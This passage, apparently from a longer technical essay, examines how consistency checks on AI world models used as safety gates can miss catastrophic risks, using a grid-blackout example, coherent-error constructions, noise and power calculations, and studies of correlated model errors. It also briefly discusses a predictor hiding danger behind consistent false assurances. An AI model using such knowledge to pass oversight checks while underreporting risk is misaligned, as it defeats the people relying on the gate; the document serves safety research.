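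A single pass mark cannot suit both ordinary events and rare catastrophes. Lowering it to 0.00008 would catch the grid error, but it would also fail a model that gives an ordinary event a 50% chance when its other answers imply 50.9%. Paleka and colleagues chose a tolerant mark because forecasters give slightly different answers each time, and a model shouldn't be discarded because its estimate of a candidate's chances moves from 48% to 50% between runs. They designed their scores for ordinary forecasting questions, where forecasters with lower scores tend to be more accurate.

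### Comparing log-odds

A better score for rare harms is the difference in log-odds, the measure behind LawZero's recent version of the gate:

ln(r/(1 − r)) − ln(p/(1 − p)).

For small probabilities, the difference in log-odds between r and p is almost exactly ln(r/p), so it depends on their ratio and not on how rare the harm is. The grid answers differ by a factor of 100, which is 4.6 units of log-odds. Orders of magnitude, or powers of ten, are often easier to use. Each is about 2.3 units, so the grid answers are two orders of magnitude apart.

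Researchers who estimate rare events already use logarithms to show differences between small probabilities. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports the logarithmic error of its predictions for this purpose, along with the ordinary error, which shows differences between large probabilities.

A log-odds score can still miss the grid error if its settings exclude small probabilities. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven recent models for the probability of a claim and, in separate calls, for the numbers needed to calculate it by the total probability rule. The score was the difference in log-odds between the direct and calculated answers. Because log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1, Potash replaced every probability below 1% with 1% and every one above 99% with 99%. Both grid answers would become 1%, and the score would be zero.

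Potash also kept only questions whose true probabilities were between 10% and 90%, reasoning that models would pass trivially near 0 or 1. That makes sense for comparing models in general, but it leaves out the probabilities near 0 that a safety gate depends on.

When Potash lowered the limit from 1% to 0.1%, the average gap for Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 0.26 to 0.37, while the gap for GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at about 0.08. Gemini was the model that most often answered exactly 0 or 1, and the 1% limit had hidden some of its largest disagreements. The grid operator's tester would need a limit far below the gate's threshold, such as 1 in a billion.

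Log-odds can also make a gap look large when it doesn't affect the gate, such as one between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million. The tester can exclude these gaps by checking only those where the implied probability is above the threshold.

### Rounding and missing digits

No score can recover digits that the model leaves out. Paleka and colleagues chose the value 0.001 in their second score because earlier language-model forecasters gave at most three digits for events close to 0 or 1. To three decimal places, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000 are both 0.000, and their complements are both 1.000. In either case the two answers sum to 1, so the check passes.

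The complement check is especially vulnerable to rounding. At four decimal places, an answer of 0.9999 covers harm probabilities from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 6,700. The next answer up, 1.0000, covers everything below 1 in 20,000, including the gate's threshold. If a model habitually writes "99.99%" for anything nearly certain, its answers would imply a 1 in 10,000 chance of every harm, however remote.

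Asking for more digits may not produce more information. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models to answer test questions and rate their confidence with a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. A scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than the finer scale. Confidence in a test answer differs from a forecast, but the models may fill in extra digits out of habit in both cases.

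Asking for the harm estimate in the form "1 in how many?" can help, because it makes 1 in 1,000,000 as easy to write as 1 in 10,000. The gate must then use the same format. The tester can also rely more on pathway questions, whose answers are large enough to survive rounding. If the model rounds the grid pathway's steps to 1%, 5% and 20%, the unrounded product could be anywhere from about 1 in 23,000 to 1 in 5,900, a range too narrow to explain a hundredfold gap.

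### Estimates from simulation

Some world models might estimate a probability by simulating many futures and counting how often the harm occurs. The number of simulations then limits how small a probability such a model can detect.

Suppose a blackout has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in each simulated future. With 400 runs, the chance of seeing at least one is about 4%. The other 96% of the time, the model's harm estimate is zero. If one blackout appears, the estimate is 1 in 400, which is 25 times too high. It takes about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one blackout, and about 3 million for an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000,000.

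The complement check reveals little about such a model. If both probabilities come from the same runs, the futures with and without a blackout always add up to the total, so the check cannot fail. If they come from separate runs, any disagreement is sampling noise.

Simulating the pathway in stages takes far fewer runs. The model could use 400 runs to estimate how often a fault reaches the controllers, 400 that start from such a fault, and 400 that start after the protection system has failed. At the grid pathway's probabilities, the blackout's final stage would occur in about 80 of its 400 runs. Multiplying the fractions of runs in which each stage occurred would typically give a result within a factor of about 1.7 of the correct value, from 1,200 runs in total. This works only if the simulator can start partway along the pathway, and it covers only the pathway the tester chose.

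Another method is to simulate a world in which the harm is more common and then correct for the difference. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies this method, called importance sampling, to harmful outputs from language models. It draws responses from an unsafe model and weights each one by how likely the model under test is to produce it. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. With ordinary sampling, 500 samples would have a 5% chance of containing at least one such output. A grid simulator could similarly make faults more frequent and give the resulting blackouts less weight.

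Extrapolation takes even less compute, but it can underestimate the risk. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability that any one of up to 90,000 queries would draw harmful chemical or biological information from a model. They fitted a trend to the ten highest probabilities in the sample. Their predictions were within a factor of ten of the real value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to the whole sample, was too low 72% of the time. In the grid example, an estimate that was too low by a factor of ten would put the harm at the gate's threshold.

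### Noise and power

Log-odds make small errors visible, but they also magnify random variation. If a model answers 0.0001% to one wording of a question and 0.001% to another, the answers differ by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, but the difference is tenfold on a logarithmic scale.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked language models to judge the same events repeatedly. The answers varied most for events of middling probability and less for events near 0 or 1, as people's do. Answers near zero could still vary a great deal relative to their size. If answers varied like the share of heads in 100 tosses of a biased coin, the standard deviation would fall from 5 percentage points at a probability of 50% to 0.1 points at a probability of 1 in 10,000, but that would still be ten times the probability itself.

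Because of this noise, a tester needs to know a check's power, the chance that it flags an error of a given size when one is present. Power depends on the false-alarm rate, the chance that the check flags a model whose answers differ only because of noise.

Suppose that a model's answers to reworded versions of a question vary independently and follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude. About two thirds of the answers would then be within a factor of five of the model's typical answer.

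With one answer for p and one for r, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 0.7 × √2, or 0.99 orders of magnitude. To keep false alarms to 5%, the tester can flag only gaps larger than 1.96 standard deviations, or 1.94 orders of magnitude. A real hundredfold gap is two orders, just over the limit, so the tester will miss it about half the time. Averaging four answers for each of p and r halves the standard deviation and lowers the limit to 0.97 orders.

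| Answers on each side | Power for a threefold gap | Power for a tenfold gap | Power for a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 17% | 52% |
| 4 | 16% | 52% | 98% |
| 16 | 49% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

Passing the check with one answer on each side is weak evidence against a hundredfold error. Even with four answers on each side, the check would miss a tenfold error about half the time, and a tenfold error is enough to make a harm with a 1 in 20,000 chance appear to fall below the grid operator's threshold.

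A tester who cares only about underestimates can flag only gaps where the implied probability is the higher of the two. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, a test using single answers then detects a hundredfold gap 65% of the time, up from 52%.

Running more checks makes each one less sensitive if the tester keeps the overall false-alarm rate fixed. With 20 independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a coherent model has a 64% chance of failing at least one. To keep the overall rate at 5%, the tester can allow each check a rate of only 0.25%. A check that compares four answers on each side would then catch a hundredfold gap 85% of the time instead of 98%, and one that compares single answers would catch it only 16% of the time.

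Pathway questions may help here too, if answers about moderate probabilities vary less. Suppose answers for each of the three steps in the grid pathway scatter by 0.2 orders of magnitude, while the harm estimate still scatters by 0.7. Asking each of the four questions once would detect the hundredfold gap 73% of the time. Most of the remaining noise comes from the harm estimate, so repeating that question helps most. Asking it four times and each step once would raise the detection rate to 98%.

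The assumed noise may be too high or too low. When Potash reworded questions, the gap between the direct and calculated answers varied by 0.16 to 0.64 units of log-odds (0.07 to 0.28 orders of magnitude), depending on the model. This is much less than the 0.99 orders in the worked case. If the gap varied by 0.28 orders for rare harms too, one answer on each side would catch even a tenfold gap about 95% of the time. But Potash's questions had probabilities between 10% and 90%, and models may behave differently on rare events.

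In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) studied three kinds of model for UK wind speeds, from simple formulas to flexible neural networks. None of them, not even the neural networks, gave calibrated forecasts of extreme winds. They also note that forecasts can pass the standard calibration checks and still be unreliable for extremes. The grid operator's tester should therefore measure noise on questions about harms as rare as the blackout before choosing a pass mark.

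### What averaging can remove

The power figures assume that each new answer is independent, but repeating a question may produce the same answer. *Dutch Books for Language Models* reports that GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer on all five attempts for 95% of its questions. Averaging the attempts reduced the arbitrage profit only slightly. Rewording the question is more likely to reveal how much the answers vary.

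Asking for several estimates in one reply is not a good substitute. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for five estimates at a time. The model can see its earlier estimates when it writes each new one, so the five are not independent. In one experiment, asking the model to attach a weight to each estimate increased its average error on probability problems by 2.75 percentage points. The weights themselves had almost no effect on the average, so the error grew because the extra request made the estimates worse.

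The tester should also average on the logarithmic scale. If three answers are 1 in 1,000,000 and the fourth is 1 in 100, the ordinary average is about 1 in 400, almost entirely because of the one high answer. The logarithmic average is 1 in 100,000. With the noise assumed in the worked case, ordinary averages would be about 3.7 times the model's typical answer.

Averaging more answers reduces the noise but not a bias that appears in every wording. Potash separated the two by asking some questions in three wordings. The variation among the three gaps gives an estimate of the noise. Their average still contains a third of the noise variance, and subtracting that leaves the persistent bias.

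GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26, and similar noise. But the persistent part of the gap was 0.11 for GLM, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.28 for Gemini. Averaging over wordings would remove much of GLM's inconsistency but leave much of Gemini's. Potash could distinguish the persistent part from zero for four of the seven models.

A tester can at least find a persistent gap between answers. If the estimates were about 1 in 1,000,000 for the grid blackout and about 99.9999% for no blackout under every wording, collecting more answers would only measure that agreement more precisely, and the blackout estimate would still be a hundred times too low.

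## Errors that satisfy every consistency check

A coherent error is a wrong estimate that fits all of a world model's other answers. Anyone can construct a hypothetical example for any catastrophe and any harm estimate, and ordinary gaps in knowledge can also produce coherent errors.

### How to build a coherent error

Let P be the true probability distribution and H the catastrophe. By the total probability rule, the true probability of any event A is a weighted average of its probability with the catastrophe and its probability without it:

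P(A) = P(H) × P(A given H) + (1 − P(H)) × P(A given not H).

Now keep both of those conditional probabilities and change only the weight. Pick any number ε between 0 and 1, and define

Q(A) = ε × P(A given H) + (1 − ε) × P(A given not H).

Suppose that a world model takes all its answers from Q. The answers are coherent if Q is a probability distribution, which has three requirements:

- No event may have a negative probability. Q(A) is an average of two numbers that are zero or more, so it is never negative.
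- A certain event must have probability 1. Both conditional probabilities are then 1, and ε + (1 − ε) = 1.
- The probabilities of two events that cannot both happen must add up. They add up with the catastrophe and without it, so they also add up in the average.

Q therefore passes every check exactly, so every violation score in the previous section would be zero. Setting A equal to H gives Q's harm estimate. Since P(H given H) is 1 and P(H given not H) is 0, Q(H) = ε, which can be any probability we choose.

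The other answers barely change. Subtracting the first formula from the second gives

Q(A) − P(A) = (ε − P(H)) × (P(A given H) − P(A given not H)).

The last bracket is always between −1 and 1, so none of the model's probabilities can be wrong by more than the difference between ε and P(H). In the grid example, P(H) is 0.0001 and ε is 0.000001, a difference of 0.000099. The model's probabilities for a storm, a software crash or an election result would all be within a hundredth of a percentage point of their true values.

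*Dutch Books for Language Models* gives a cruder example of a coherent but inaccurate forecaster, who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. A single day of trading would discredit that forecaster, but thousands of ordinary forecasts would not discredit Q, because its Brier score would be almost identical to that of the true probabilities. Q even describes the catastrophe correctly, since Q(A given H) equals P(A given H). The model would give the right answers about what a three-day blackout would do to hospitals and be wrong only about how likely the blackout is.

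### The trace in the precursors

The limit of 0.0001 applies only to unconditional answers. Conditional answers can move much further. For any evidence E, Bayes' rule gives the model's odds of the catastrophe as

Q(H given E) / Q(not H given E) = (ε / (1 − ε)) × (P(E given H) / P(E given not H)).

The first factor is the model's starting odds, which are a hundred times too low in the grid example. The second factor measures how strongly the evidence points to a catastrophe, and the model's value for it is correct. The model's odds of a blackout therefore stay a hundred times too low, whatever evidence it receives.

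Take the three steps of the grid pathway again. Suppose that 1%, 5% and 20% are their true probabilities and that every blackout the update could cause happens this way. The true probability of a blackout given a fault is 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01. Under Q, the calculation is:

- Every blackout involves a fault, so Q(blackout and fault) = ε = 0.000001.
- Faults without a blackout have a true probability of 0.0099, which Q hardly changes, so Q(fault) is about 0.0099.
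- Q(blackout given fault) is 0.000001 / 0.0099, or about 0.0001.

The table shows the answers under Q and under a second coherent error, which is constructed the same way but lowers the probability of the fault instead of the blackout.

| Question | True answer | Blackout reweighted | Fault reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the blackout happen? | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
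| Does a fault reach the controllers? | 1% | 0.99% | 0.01% |
| Does protection fail, given a fault? | 5% | 4.05% | 5% |
| Does the blackout follow, given both? | 20% | 0.25% | 20% |
| Does the blackout follow, given a fault? | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |

In both wrong columns the three steps multiply to 1 in 1,000,000, so the pathway check passes. But one error is much easier for an operator to discover than the other. If the error is in the fault probability, 1,000 past updates would have produced about ten faults where the model predicts 0.1, and the operator would see the discrepancy in the maintenance log.

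If the error is in the step from protection failure to lasting blackout, the operator can't detect it from the log, because the model predicts 9.9 faults instead of 10. Injecting 200 faults into a test system would produce about ten protection failures where the model predicts eight, a difference that chance could easily explain. Only the last step is badly wrong, and it has the least data. Ten real protection failures would lead to two lasting blackouts on average, while the model predicts 0.025, but the operator would have to suffer those blackouts to collect the evidence.

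Expert knowledge can sometimes replace the missing data. Suppose engineers know that once a region has lost all its main transformers, a long blackout follows 99% of the time. The true odds are 99 to 1, and the model's odds are a hundred times lower, so its estimate would be about 50%. An engineer would immediately recognize that this is wrong, even though it is perfectly consistent with the model's other estimates.

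If coherent predictions underestimate the probability of the blackout, they must also underestimate the probability of some step along the pathway to it, but that may be a step nobody has observed. Precursor frequencies can reveal a coherent error only if it affects events common enough to count.

### Where coherent errors come from

Coherent errors can arise without anyone deliberately reweighting a distribution. A world model that learns by Bayesian updating starts with a probability for each theory it considers and revises these probabilities as data arrive. The resulting posterior is always a probability distribution, so it is coherent however poor the data are. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues prove their safety result relative to this posterior and leave open whether it reflects the relevant hazards. Training that matched the posterior perfectly would reproduce any mistake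 in it.

Predictions can pass every consistency check and still be wrong if the data or theories behind them leave out a hazard. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected the contribution of the bomb's lithium-7. The fallout contaminated inhabited islands and killed a crew member of a Japanese fishing boat. Comparing the designers' predictions with each other could not have revealed the omission if they all came from the same incomplete model.

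A single wrong assumption about causes can produce errors that satisfy every consistency check. Suppose the world model assumes that the grid's main and backup controllers fail independently, each with probability 1 in 1,000. It gives 1 in 1,000 for a backup failure given a main failure, and 1 in 1,000,000 for both, which satisfies the conditional check. If a tenth of main failures come from a software flaw that the backup shares, the true probability of both is about 1 in 10,000. Every answer that depends on the two controllers is then wrong in the same direction.

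The definition of harm can also leave out serious damage. An update that caused daily ten-hour outages for a month might do as much damage as a three-day blackout without counting as H. The world model could estimate the probability of H perfectly and still miss this damage, and every related question would have the same omission. Bengio and colleagues (2024) list as an open problem how to translate natural-language definitions of harm into something a model can estimate.

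Even if harm is well defined, some of it may go unrecorded. The same paper compares two theories that a world model might learn, one that predicts when harm occurs and one that predicts when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so more data never changes their relative weights. When a harmful event goes unrecorded, the theory about records fits the data better, and the model shifts weight towards the wrong theory.

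Suppose the grid's outage log runs on the same network as the controllers, so a blackout that starts in the controllers usually stops the log too. If 99 out of 100 such blackouts leave no entry, a model that has learned to predict log entries would give a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 when the true probability is 1 in 10,000. Its estimates for shorter blackouts, causes and later effects could all describe logged events too, and they would be consistent with each other.

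As a partial defence, Bengio and colleagues propose keeping every theory that is plausible enough and using the highest harm probability among them. If the bar for plausibility is low, both theories will probably still be in the set when the records are about to fail for the first time. If the correct theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the gate could block the first attempt. But a low bar makes the gate too cautious. In their toy experiment, a gate with a very low bar rejected almost every action. With a high bar, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing harm.

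Finally, fixing a violation can make forecasts consistent but still wrong. In the earlier pathway test, lowering the last step from 20% to 0.2% would make the answers agree but leave the harm estimate a hundred times too low. Yuan and colleagues warn that adjusting forecasts only until they agree may improve one at the expense of another. They propose comparing the evidence behind the conflicting forecasts instead.

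### The chance that the reasoning is flawed

Ord and colleagues give a general reason to distrust very small probabilities. When a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

In the example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. Its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds 1 in a million to the total probability, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure. The total would be almost the same if the report had found 1 in a trillion.

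A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. In hospitals, where mistakes can be fatal, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a dose error.

They also examine a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, which used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk of a planet-destroying accident below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is over a million times the limit it was meant to establish. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a real flaw. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody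 would be here to observe it. Their corrected limit was lower, at 1 in a trillion per year, so in this case the flaw had not concealed a danger.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 1 in 10⁴⁰. Any realistic estimate of the chance that the physics is wrong would be far larger than that.

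A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower, but Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is close to zero, almost every alternative is higher. Their argument is weaker where it relies on P(X given not A), the probability of the catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, which they admit is very hard to estimate. For example, a flawed proof that dropping a pencil is safe does not make dropping it dangerous. They also accept that their own argument may be wrong, but calculate that even a 10% chance that it is right would raise the estimate of 1 in a billion to about 1 in 10 million.

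The same formula applies to the grid. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the world model lacks an important mechanism, and a 1% chance of the blackout if it does. The total chance of the blackout is then about 1 in 10,000, even though the model's own estimate is 1 in 1,000,000. If the chance of the blackout given a missing mechanism stayed at 1%, the total would be below the gate's threshold only if the chance of a missing mechanism were less than about 1 in 1,100.

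A tester could put these questions to the world model and use the answers in a total probability check. If the model gave 1% for each, those answers would contradict its harm estimate. If it gave 1 in 1,000,000 for the chance of a missing mechanism, the check would pass, but the answer would still be useful to the tester, because very few forecasting systems could justify that much confidence in their own completeness. Even so, the check cannot rule out every error. Ord and colleagues note that an argument can allow for errors in its parts but never fully for its own failure, which would take a further argument.

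A second argument that does not depend on the first can reduce the risk from a flaw in the first. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that microscopic black holes should evaporate. They also argued, from observations, that very dense stars would not have survived as long as they have if such black holes could grow quickly. The danger could be real only if both arguments failed.

### Asking several models

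The equivalent for a gate would be a second world model, preferably from a different developer. Suppose two models each miss 1% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same action only 0.01% of the time. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.6, that rises to about 0.6%, and the second model fails to catch about 60% of the first one's errors.

Language models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set the figures were 42% and 13%. When wrong, models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different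 companies with different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with accuracy across 130 models. A more accurate model is less likely to miss a hazard, but adding a second one gives less protection than its accuracy suggests.

Multiple-choice questions are very different from harm estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) offers a closer comparison. The researchers gave 15 small and medium-sized open models 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate roughly, and measured the errors in orders of magnitude. All the models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After the researchers removed this tendency, the errors of different models still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. An audit suggested that mistakes in the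 answer key were not the main cause.

Combining the answers helped little. Averaging thirty answers from the same model typically reduced the error by 1.7%, but the reduction would have been at least 74% if each model's errors on a question had cancelled out. Mixed teams of five similarly accurate models did 6.6% better than teams of copies, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. When copies of a model debated for three rounds, their disagreement fell by 93% while the error they shared stayed almost the same, so their convergence would give an operator no reason to trust the result more.

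Evidence from forecasts of real events is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. But it defined error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for every model. If two forecasters each chose 40% or 60% independently at random for evenly balanced events, their errors would have a correlation of 0.96 without any shared mistake. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), the forecasts of seven models for 104 football matches had an average correlation of 0.943. Good forecasters should agree to some extent, so this does not prove that the models made the same mistakes. However, consulting all seven added little, and their average forecast was only slightly more accurate than a typical model's.

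For a catastrophe, the important quantity is how often every model is wrong at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine it. If three models are each wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, two cases are possible. In the first, all three are wrong together a quarter of the time, and exactly one is wrong the rest of the time. In the second, exactly two are wrong three quarters of the time and none is wrong the rest of the time, so the three are never all wrong together.

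Chen then tested 67 models from 21 developers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), about twice the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. The true rate is uncertain because the count is small, but the result suggests that some problems make every model fail for a common reason, and that pairwise comparisons understate how often this happens.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined why a panel of four models had unanimously given answers that were marked wrong on six questions. Four of the six were real errors, and each came from a convention or rule of thumb that all the models shared. For example, in one chemistry question every model gave the energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared, so a user could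 not have relied on their confidence to spot the errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proposes giving less weight to agreement among models whose errors are correlated. This requires estimating the correlation, which nobody can measure directly for catastrophes.

Combining models whose predictions differ can help. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the best way to combine five forecasts on 113 real-world questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made similar predictions. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model alone, but it was the hardest to replace in the best combination because its predictions differed more from the others. Leaving it out lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100, while leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. But the combined forecasts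 could not go below 5% or above 95%, so the experiment can't show whether combining different models helps with rare events.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 forecasters in 16 groups. In 11 of the groups, some pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest one. Adding more forecasters did not consistently help. The successful method learned from past outcomes how much weight to give each forecaster, but a safety gate has no such outcomes for catastrophes.

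An operator with several world models can use the highest harm estimate among them instead of the average. Bengio and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. An average or a majority vote can override the correct member, but the highest harm estimate on the committee is never below the true one. For the grid, this would mean blocking the update if any model put the risk above the threshold. The rule works only if at least one model accounts for the hazard. Models trained on the same public documents may all lack a fact that exists only in a manufacturer's fault reports, so access to those reports could help more than adding another model.

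### What coherence still rules out

Most errors make a model's answers inconsistent with each other. If the errors vary from one answer to the next, the answers will rarely satisfy an equation such as the pathway check. If a model estimates each step carefully but gives a catastrophe a tiny probability by default, the check will expose the conflict, as it did in the original grid test. A model with a low harm estimate can pass only if it also gives low estimates elsewhere, and people may be able to dispute those.

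The strongest argument for relying on consistency comes from a 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues. A predictor that hides a danger would have to give many false assurances that agree with each other and with a cover story, and they argue that few possible predictors do this. That does not by itself show that training is unlikely to produce one. They also argue that when a harm estimate is built from explicit steps, it cannot be reasonable at every step and still dangerously low without some loss of consistency or accuracy.

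In a long chain, small errors at each step can combine into a large one. If a hundredfold underestimate is spread evenly across the three steps of the grid pathway, each estimate is 4.6 times too low, which an expert might notice. Over ten steps, each estimate needs to be only 1.6 times too low, and over thirty steps only 1.2 times. Few experts could rule out errors of that size in the probability of an unusual equipment failure. However, the errors must all be in the same direction, which is improbable if they are independent.

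Errors are not independent when they have a common cause. A model that wrongly treats the protection system as completely reliable will underestimate the probability of every event that follows a protection failure, even if it has no hidden goal and is not trying to deceive anyone. The better the model is at keeping its answers consistent, the more consistently it will apply that mistake.

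## What experiments show about consistency and accuracy

A world model can pass every consistency check and still be wrong about a catastrophe, but such errors might be uncommon in practice. If consistent forecasters were nearly always accurate, passing the checks would be good evidence for a harm estimate. Several experiments have compared consistency with accuracy, all on events far more common than a grid blackout.

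### Comparisons between forecasters

Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistency could stand in for accuracy before outcomes are known. They built 15 forecasters on eight language models from 2024, using most of the models both with and without written reasoning. They measured accuracy on 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 generated from news articles, all of which resolved after the models' training data ended. They measured consistency with ten checks, giving most forecasters 500 groups of related questions for each check.

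The table shows the correlation between the forecasters' average violation scores and their average Brier scores. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Arbitrage score, forecasting sites | Arbitrage score, news | Frequentist score, forecasting sites | Frequentist score, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
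| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Results on the two conditional checks tracked accuracy well on both sets of questions. This is encouraging for pathway questions, which use the chained version. The negation check also tracked accuracy well on one set, but on the other, forecasters with fewer negation errors tended to be less accurate.

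A forecaster can pass some checks without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always answers 50% passes the negation, paraphrase and total probability checks. The same forecaster fails the conditional check, because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. This may be one reason the conditional check was more informative.

The correlations are less precise than they look because they come from at most 14 forecasters. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters that did worse than answering 50% to everything, because including them would have unfairly strengthened the result. If the 14 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.76 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.92, and from −0.75 to 0.21 for the correlation of −0.36. Many of the forecasters share a model, so the real uncertainty is larger. The 0.92 is also probably an overestimate, because it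 is the highest of 40 noisy correlations.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar found a similar pattern in 15 newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They picked 50 trading days and two stocks for each day, showed the models each stock's previous 60 daily returns, and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 combinations of ranges, each in a separate query. In one case, a model gave a 40% probability to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to one or the other. The first two probabilities add up to 78.33%, so a bettor could guarantee a profit of 0.011 per unit staked.

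The models' ranking by coherence nearly matched their ranking by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The average guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 could be separated by profit, but only 32 by Brier score.

The narrow range of Brier scores does not mean that the models were almost equally accurate. If an event has true probability P and a forecaster states q, the expected Brier score is

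P(1 − P) + (q − P)².

The P(1 − P) part comes from chance, so even perfect probabilities do not score zero, as *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) explains. If the stock returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster who knew that distribution exactly would still average about 0.205 on these questions. Only (q − P)² depends on the forecaster, and because it is squared, moderate errors add little to the score. If the best model's probabilities were exactly right, the gap of 0.019 would mean that the worst model's probabilities were typically off by about 14 percentage points.

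Memorization could account for some of the correlation. The test covers August to December 2025, and several of the models were trained on data from after that period. A model that had memorized a day's return would get a better Brier score and also give perfectly coherent answers.

### Why consistency and accuracy go together

Part of the link between consistency and accuracy is mathematical. The true probabilities are coherent, so answers that are far from coherent must be far from the truth. The guaranteed profit equals the smallest change that would make the answers coherent, so their largest error must be at least that large. For Mistral Small 3.2, the largest error among the 14 answers must therefore have averaged at least 20 percentage points. A guaranteed profit of zero puts no upper limit on the error, so coherent answers can still be far from the truth.

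General ability may explain much of the rest. More capable models tend to be better at both logic and forecasting, and Paleka and colleagues accept that this accounts for some of their correlation. For comparison, they correlated the forecasters' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and found correlations of 0.55 for the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined consistency scores correlated more strongly with the Brier scores, at 0.62 to 0.85 and 0.49 to 0.66, so consistency may provide some information that the exam does not. But one exam is a crude measure of ability. If consistency and accuracy each had a correlation of 0.8 with ability and were otherwise unconnected, they would still have a correlation of 0.64 with each other.

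If a model's general ability drives both its consistency and its accuracy, making it more consistent need not make it more accurate. Yuan and colleagues asked a language model without special training to reconcile conflicting forecasts. It removed every inconsistency, but the Brier score, a measure of forecast error, got 4% worse.

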